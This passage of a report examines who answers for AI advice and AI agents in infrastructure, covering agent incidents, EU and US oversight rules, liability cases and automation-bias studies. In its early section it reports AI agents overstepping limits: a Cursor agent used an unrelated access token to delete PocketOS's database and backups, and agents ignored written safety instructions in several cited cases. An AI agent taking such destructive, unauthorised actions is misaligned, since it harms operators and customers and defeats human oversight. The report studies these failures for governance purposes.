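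Amazon blamed the outage on user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Its spokesperson told The Stack that its Kiro agent asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". A senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire framed the dispute as being about who or what is responsible when an agent goes wrong.

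The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person with the same role could also have deleted the system, so the permissions were too broad whoever was using them. But Amazon's explanation leaves open whether a competent engineer would have chosen to delete it, and a description of Kiro's default settings doesn't establish that anyone approved the deletion. Amazon later introduced a new approval rule, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

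The third case happened at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment on 24 April. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes how the agent ran into a credential problem, searched the code and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. This erased both the production database and its backups, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

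Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" by both the AI and the infrastructure providers. His own company presumably contributed too, because somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Railway later recovered the data and extended a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a delay is a useful alternative to prior approval, because the agent can still give the order but a person has two days to cancel it.

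An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without having access to the running system. Amazon's retail website suffered four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

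What changed afterwards is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Whichever version is right, the engineer had the authority to act and remains accountable for that action. Still, calling the cause unrelated to AI seems odd when the advice was wrong, particularly as Amazon updated its internal guidance to prevent a repeat.

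Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *AI Agents in Production* (2026), an article by the training company Ardan Labs, describes the vendor Eon's count of 33 public cases in which agents damaged live systems. In at least seven, the agent went ahead despite written safety instructions or settings. But 29 of the 33 were self-reported and 18 came from one coding tool's public list of problems, so the count can't establish a rate. It also doesn't show how often agents fix live systems without trouble, because few people publish reports of those cases.

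In the Microsoft and Pfizer survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 86% of the developers who rated the relevant guidelines wanted to prohibit AI from changing production systems, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own, and 84% wanted to prohibit it from making emergency decisions or contacting stakeholders on its own. One developer disagreed, saying that agents should have their own identities and production access, with a human still in control.

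### Patching in a hurry

AI also puts pressure on running systems from outside, by finding security holes faster than organisations can comfortably close them. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA's network and the US National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

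The NSA outage has the clearest connection with AI. AI had recently helped to find serious security holes in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that an internal network was offline during scheduled maintenance.

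The water utility faces the same choice over its supervisory server, and it has less and less time to make it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's warning that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the vulnerability it fixes. A supplier's patch can therefore help attackers on the day it comes out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the reporters that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at patching them. If he is right, the utility will get more urgent warnings without equally good fixes.

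Urgency also tends to weaken approval procedures. In a survey of 202 senior AI executives at large organisations by the consultancy EY, cited by Ardan Labs, 98% reported formal AI governance policies, but 47% said their organisation had failed to apply its governance processes during urgent deployments. The survey covers AI projects in general, so it may not describe how control rooms behave, but staff may well skip a three-week procedure if they expect an attack the next day.

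The operations director could prepare for this by approving a small emergency action in advance. If CISA reported attacks exploiting the server's vulnerability, the security team could immediately disconnect the server from the office network, provided that staff had tested running the plant that way. Staff can reverse a disconnection in minutes, but a failed patch could take much longer to undo. Installing the patch should therefore still require a decision at the time and a tested way to return to the old version. The operator on duty should also be able to postpone the installation, because the director may not know that a storm has already disabled one pumping station.

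## Whom does the law hold responsible when AI gave the advice?

The law can hold the water utility's staff responsible under two kinds of rules. Some rules assign responsibility to a person in advance, and a regulator can enforce them even if nobody gets hurt. Liability rules apply after harm, when a court decides who must pay for it. A person can lose a lawsuit despite having met every duty assigned in advance, and breaching one of those duties doesn't always lead to a claim.

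Most of the advance rules relevant to AI and security are European, so we will assume for now that the utility is in an EU country.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover advice to engineers?

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of an AI system, which develops and sells it, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers.

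The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it, as well as "the necessary support". If these duties applied to the automatic cut of remote access, the utility would probably breach them by telling the night operator to oversee the cut without giving them the authority to restore the connection.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A model that reaches the market before its deadline stays exempt, including copies sold later, until its design changes significantly.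 Systems that public authorities use must still comply by August 2030, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Unlike a town's water department, a private water company could therefore run an unchanged system for decades without these duties.

Even after December 2027, the Act probably won't cover the AI reviewer. For infrastructure, the high-risk rules apply only to "safety components", which *Recital 55* of the Act describes as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines also require that the government has designated the utility as a critical entity, which it might not do for a small town's utility. The draft also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, as the reviewer is. The Act's other high-risk categories cover areas such as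 hiring, education and policing, so they don't include engineering advice either.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* make it hard to say when AI that advises on safety counts as high-risk. One example includes AI that detects anomalies in power grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. Another excludes AI that detects such anomalies for an operator to check. A supplier could easily describe the same product either way. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so the difference can't be that a person makes the final decision.

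It is also odd that AI cameras guarding an electricity site's perimeter are high-risk but AI that monitors its network for intruders is not, since an intruder could do as much damage by either route. The network monitor in the Commission's example only alerts staff, and it runs separately from the control systems. The utility's automatic cut would act on connections to the controllers, so a regulator might classify it differently. Under the July amendments, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, and the Commission drafted its examples before those amendments became law. The utility should therefore not assume that the automatic cut is exempt.

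Where the Act does apply, it may require too little of deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many recommendations an engineer must review in the time available. The July amendments also weakened a duty that applies to every AI system, including the reviewer. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

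### Duties on boards and senior managers

Laws that pay little attention to AI cover the reviewer better because they regulate the decision rather than the tool. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which each member state turns into national law, sets security duties for important services, including drinking water. Organisations covered by the directive must have policies on risk analysis and system security, control access, and handle vulnerabilities. Under Article 20, as given in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the organisation's management body must approve and oversee these measures, and "can be held liable" if the organisation breaks the rules.

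The board of an EU utility would have to approve the security policy, and probably the network split as well, whoever proposed them. The head of security would presumably still decide on individual firewall rules. The directive doesn't specify how closely a board must read what it approves.

For the most critical organisations, NIS2 requires national law to allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an organisation ignores orders and then misses a final deadline, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from holding a management role there. The ban ends once the organisation complies. It can't apply to public administration bodies, so the head of a private water company is more exposed to it than the head of a town department.

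The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It comes closer than NIS2 to separating architecture, risk and operation. The management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk and decides how much of it the firm will tolerate. It also approves a strategy that must explain the firm's reference architecture. Changes to systems need testing and approval under a process that managers have agreed. The firm must be able to cut network connections instantly, and it may use automated mechanisms to isolate systems during an attack.

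DORA thus permits something like the utility's automatic cut while keeping the board responsible for the rules behind it. It also requires board members to maintain enough knowledge to understand and assess technology risk. A director who knew only what was in the AI's summary would probably not meet that requirement.

In Britain, the Senior Managers regime goes further by holding named individuals responsible. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can act against the manager if it shows that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers may delegate work, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee the result. The Treasury and the regulators consulted in July 2025 on simplifying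 the regime, and their proposals kept this personal duty.

One case under the regime closely resembles the approval of AI advice. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed at once and locked many of them out of their accounts. Sabis, a technology company in the same banking group, had built the platform and was to run it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that Sabis was ready. Relying on the supplier's word did not count as a reasonable step, so an executive who accepts an AI system's finding that a migration is safe could face the same criticism.

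In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. The text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety, rights or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to design public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed. It therefore covers some engineering advice that the EU's Act does not, but it binds only federal agencies and excludes national security systems.

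Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. Agencies must let trained officials accept such risks at the "lowest appropriate level". By contrast, under the authorization rules for federal computer systems, a senior official must accept the risk and can't delegate that decision. The first official signs to accept the risk of using an AI tool, and the second to accept the risk of operating a whole system. Neither signature is approval of a particular recommendation. Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the safeguards, and the officer can't delegate that power to a subordinate.

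The term "principal basis" leaves some room for avoidance, because an engineer who read the AI analysis alongside two other reports could say it was only one input among several. The memorandum counts risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the signature is required only for high-impact uses.

| Rules | Who is named | For which decision | Can they delegate it? | What the rules say about AI advice | Sanction |
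|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applied) | Overseers chosen by the deployer | Whether to follow, override or stop a high-risk system | The deployer may choose anyone with competence, training and authority | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Fines on the organisation |
| NIS2, Article 20 | The management body | Approving and overseeing security measures | The work, but not the approval | Nothing specific | Fines, personal liability, temporary ban on a chief executive |
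| DORA, Article 5 | The management body of a financial firm | Technology risk, including how much to tolerate | The work, but not ultimate responsibility | Nothing specific | Penalties on the firm and possibly on board members |
| UK Senior Managers regime | The senior manager for that area | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Yes, with proper oversight | Nothing specific | Fine or ban on the individual |
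| M-25-21 | The official who signs; the chief AI officer for waivers | Accepting the risk of a high-impact use; waiving a safeguard | Acceptance can go to a lower level, waivers can't | Risks count even if AI only informs a decision | The agency must stop using the AI |

The AI Act's fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the myctrl.tools compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. Under DORA, penalties on individual board members depend on each country's law, according to Few-Wiegratz's *DORA Management Body Requirements* (2026).

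American company law is more lenient with directors, but it may protect them less when they rely on AI advice than when they rely on human advice. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. An AI system is none of these, so a board that relied on the security chief's report about the AI's findings would have firmer protection than one that relied directly on the AI's risk score. The statute also protects reliance on the company's records, and a lawyer could argue that a stored AI report is one, but that argument would be weak.

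### Who pays for a wrong recommendation?

Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly lists an old supplier connection to the chlorine controllers as necessary, and the network engineer approves a firewall rule that keeps it open. An intruder uses the connection to raise the chlorine dose, and 200 customers fall ill and sue.

In a negligence claim, the customers would have to show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful engineer would have done, and so caused their illness. The AI's confidence would be no defence if a phone call to the supplier would have exposed the mistake. If no competent engineer could have found the mistake, she would probably win even if she had barely looked, because a proper check would not have prevented the illness.

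American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a full check of the connection costs $2,000, and an unchecked connection carries a one in a thousand chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so skipping the check looks negligent. But P × L has to mean the loss that the check would prevent. If an engineer's check catches only one such error in ten, it saves $1,000 on average and costs twice that. On those numbers, she was not careless to skip it. The utility may have been careless to rely on a tool whose errors its staff could hardly ever catch.

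Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and they don't automatically accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable care. In 1932 Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. If AI review becomes cheap and clearly good at finding exposed controllers, a utility that refuses to use it could face a similar argument.

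The customers would sue the utility first, because it has more money than the engineer. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. The utility could also be negligent itself, for instance by giving the engineer forty rules to approve in an afternoon. A utility owned by a town may have partial immunity.

Employer liability depends on an employee having done wrong. Software is not an employee, so an error in the AI's output is not enough to make the employer liable on this basis. If the engineer checked carefully and the utility chose and tested the tool sensibly, a court might find that nobody was negligent. The customers would then bear their own losses, unless they could recover them from the company that made the AI.

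Product liability offers a way to do that, since a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. But courts have traditionally not treated advice as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It said software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. An AI system that maps a network's connections seems closer to an aeronautical chart than to a mushroom guide.

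The EU's new Product Liability Directive will settle part of this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets injured people claim from the maker. The maker can't reduce its liability to them by arguing that someone else also contributed to the harm. An engineer's careless approval would therefore not protect the AI company from claims by the 200 customers, although the company could try to recover part of the money from the utility. However, the directive does not count information as a product, so the AI company might argue that its software worked properly and merely produced a wrong statement.

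Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the utility cannot. Whether it can recover its repair costs and lost income depends on its contract with the AI supplier, which will often cap damages and include an instruction to check the output. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so each country's own law still governs negligence.

### What the courts have decided so far

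There seems to be no leading case yet on an engineer who approved a wrong AI recommendation. The closest rulings concern a website, a test car, a driver-assistance system and a set of court filings.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow that. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including fees and interest.

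The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website is persuasive, and would make it hard for the utility to blame the AI reviewer. The decision is less helpful to the engineer, because the tribunal thought it reasonable for a passenger to trust the chatbot without checking another page, but checking is part of an engineer's job.

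In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The system's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving and had recently cut the crew from two people to one.

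The board found that the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's weak safety assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

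In a later case, a jury divided the blame. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida was using the company's Autopilot driver assistance when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, but in August 2025 the federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the responsibility on him and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

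The jury accepted that a maker can share the fault even when a person had agreed to supervise and plainly failed to. Another jury might respond similarly to a supplier that advertised its AI reviewer as reliable enough to follow, then relied on a contract term telling customers to check everything. However, a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and steering a car is different from reviewing a firewall rule.

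The closest match to professional approval is a case about lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama lawyer added citations invented by ChatGPT to court filings. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues who had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. She removed all three from the case but did not sanction their firm. An invented citation takes a minute to look up, so the ruling applies quite well to the unnecessary firewall connection, which is also easy to check, but much less well to a risk estimate that nobody can check.

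### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls unfairly on the human operator who happened to be closest to the failure. She compares the operator to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the companies behind it.

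She starts from the fact that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators. The public and the courts still tend to assume that whoever is at the controls is in control, so when the system fails, they hold that person more responsible than his or her actual control justifies. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the official account put much of the blame on the operators. A light on their panel showed that a signal to close had been sent to the stuck valve, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to deal with a confusing situation within seconds.

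Elish studies a few well-chosen accidents, so she shows that this pattern occurs but not how common it is. Operators in such cases may also have made real mistakes. Vasquez, for example, could have been watching the road, even though she could not have reprogrammed the car.

Those who favor holding a named person responsible reply that someone who expects to answer for a failure has a good reason to demand tests, refuse a bad tool or insist on a second review before signing. If everyone shares responsibility, each person can assume that someone else has checked. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi presented a version of this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

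The reply is convincing for people with power over the system, and Calabresi's version includes that condition. Abarca could have demanded better evidence from Sabis or argued for delaying the migration, and the threat of a fine gives the next chief information officer a reason to do so. Vasquez had no comparable power over Uber's software, its braking settings or the size of its crew. Punishing her could teach other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it could not fix the software, settings or crew size. Gaube and colleagues' warning about responsibility without the means to prevent harm applies to her almost exactly.

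The cases support Elish in part. Individuals received the criminal punishment in Tempe and the professional sanctions in Alabama, while their organisations received neither. Money came mostly from companies, as with Air Canada and Tesla, because claimants look for someone who can pay. Cases that reach a judgment are also an unusual sample, since companies settle many others, as Uber did. An engineer worried about AI advice probably has less reason to fear an enormous bill than the loss of her licence, job or reputation.

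If the automatic cut locked a technician out and a pump failed, the night operator would be in a position similar to Vasquez's. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, which would help the operator argue that the utility had failed, but this requirement may never apply to a security tool. NIS2 could help more, although it doesn't mention operators. It requires the board to approve the utility's security measures, so the operator's lawyer could ask for the minutes of the meeting where it did so.

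## Can the people who review AI advice catch its errors?

An engineer's seal, a signature accepting a risk and the AI Act's oversight duties all lose much of their value if the person reviewing the AI analysis can't tell when it is wrong. Automation bias is one of the main reasons reviewers miss such errors. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits.

### Omission and commission

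*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of experiments, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

An engineer reviewing the AI's list of 38 necessary connections for the network split could make either error. If the list leaves out a modem that a supplier installed years ago and she checks only the 38, she makes an error of omission. If she approves an old supplier connection on the list despite an email on file saying that nobody uses it, she makes an error of commission.

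In the best-known early experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students completed eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

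| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They could have checked the aid by glancing at a gauge, which is much easier than checking an AI's account of a network. But students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, so the experiment is a poor argument for doing without one.

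People who must answer for their work might be more careful than students in a laboratory, who have little reason to care. Skitka and colleagues tested this in 2000 by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with similar traps, but holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That comparison came from a later search through the data, so it may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

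Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. Requiring a named engineer to sign may therefore make her more careful at first, but there is little evidence on whether she stays more careful after signing many times.

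### Does a person with AI do better than either alone?

A person who reviews AI advice could make better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the AI would alone. Checking for this requires testing the person, the AI and the combination on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed every difference in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable.

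On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, when the task was to choose among set options. When the task was to create something, there was a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement most oversight rules describe.

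The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Two tasks from one set of experiments in the review, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the network engineer's review will add most where she knows more than the AI, for example, about which technicians need to reach which pump at night. Her review could make the results worse where the AI is better. Average accuracy is a crude guide to the value of her review because it gives missing a chlorine controller the same weight as misfiling a printer.

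Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the numbers are probably wrong, but the overall pattern is more credible because it matches the earlier review.

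The best evidence for human review with AI comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. AI scored each scan for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

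This doesn't contradict the two reviews, because the trial compared the combination with people alone, not with AI alone. There is also reason to doubt that its result would carry over to a water utility. Radiologists look for the same thing in every mammogram, and a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether they were right, so they and the AI's makers can learn from their mistakes. The utility will split its network only once, and if the AI overlooks a modem, the mistake may go unnoticed until an intruder uses it. Even among radiologists, false AI suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience in an earlier experiment.

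### Programmers, code reviewers and security analysts

Reviewing code is closer to the engineer's task than reading mammograms. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

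In the first round, the programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence four or five out of five 79% of the time, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking them whether they were sure.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The participants were 35 or younger and would never have to maintain the code, so an engineer reviewing AI advice about her own plant might do better, but she would also have far more to read than a single function.

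Two experiments from 2026 give little support for the idea that labelling the AI's work makes reviewers more alert. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read four files of human-written code with planted faults. Some passages were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer on those passages but didn't scrutinise them differently. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) varied whether the author had supposedly used AI and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer. Of the two, only seniority biased the ratings. At the utility, a proposal's reception may depend more on whose name is on it than on whether AI wrote it.

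Reviewers reject a lot of AI advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that, in 278,790 review conversations across 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of suggestions from people. These rates don't show whether developers rejected the right suggestions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. The developers found additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places they mentioned, much as the students' aid did in the cockpit.

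There is much less evidence on security analysts, who sort through alarms from intrusion detectors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts switch off whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely on the severity score the tool supplies. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked over-reliance on AI as a bigger worry than its false statements. Most wanted to keep a person in the loop. Many were willing to adopt AI anyway, citing competitive pressure.

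That study proposes an experiment that would help answer this question, in which senior and junior analysts would handle alerts under time pressure with and without AI. The closest thing so far is a small test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises. Incident summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while summaries that analysts wrote with AI took less effort and read better. An analyst who sees only the finished summary can't easily notice what it leaves out.

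### More to review and less reading

These experiments gave people a few items and time to examine them, but reviewers at work increasingly have many items and little time. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock market listing filing that Claude writes 90% of its code. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026), which summarized the amended filing. No engineer can read 45 times as much code as before. However, Anthropic sells Claude and is not a typical employer, and lines of code are a poor measure of how many decisions need review.

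*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of what happens to review because it studied a more ordinary company. It followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had called for each engineer to complete twice as many code changes. The firm met that target in ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical change also got longer, from 35 lines to 61.

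| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all changes without comment, so each reviewer gave roughly twice as many such approvals as before. This looks a lot like the routine clicking of "yes" that architects at EuroPLoP worried about.

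However, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had caught few errors, or the automated ones made up for them. The damage could also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects and outages. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

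A more worrying figure, widely repeated, is that 31% more changes now go into use with no review. It comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers and also found that production incidents per change had more than tripled. Faros sells a platform for tracking AI-assisted engineering, so it benefits when managers worry about these problems. The 31% rise also doesn't show how common unreviewed changes are, since it could mean going from 10% to 13% or from 50% to 65%. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the data don't link unreviewed changes to later failures.

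*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of the changes AI agents propose to open-source projects have no record of human review. Some owners of small projects presumably read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody reviewed is probably lower.

### Eight errors a week or seventy

Suppose a national water company uses AI to review all its plants and receives 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 2% are seriously wrong. Its staff spend ten minutes checking each one, which takes about four full-time reviewers. They catch 60% of the serious errors and wrongly reject 5% of the sound advice. The company then expands the AI's work fivefold without hiring anyone. The reviewers now have two minutes for each recommendation and catch 30% of the serious errors.

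| Per week | 1,000 recommendations | 5,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Caught | 12 | 30 |
| Let through | 8 | 70 |
| Sound advice rejected | 49 | 245 |

The volume grows five times, but the number of errors that get through grows almost nine times. If the reviewers had still caught 60% of the errors, 40 would have got through, so hurried reading accounts for the other 30. For only eight a week to get through at the new pace, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about a ninth of its current level.

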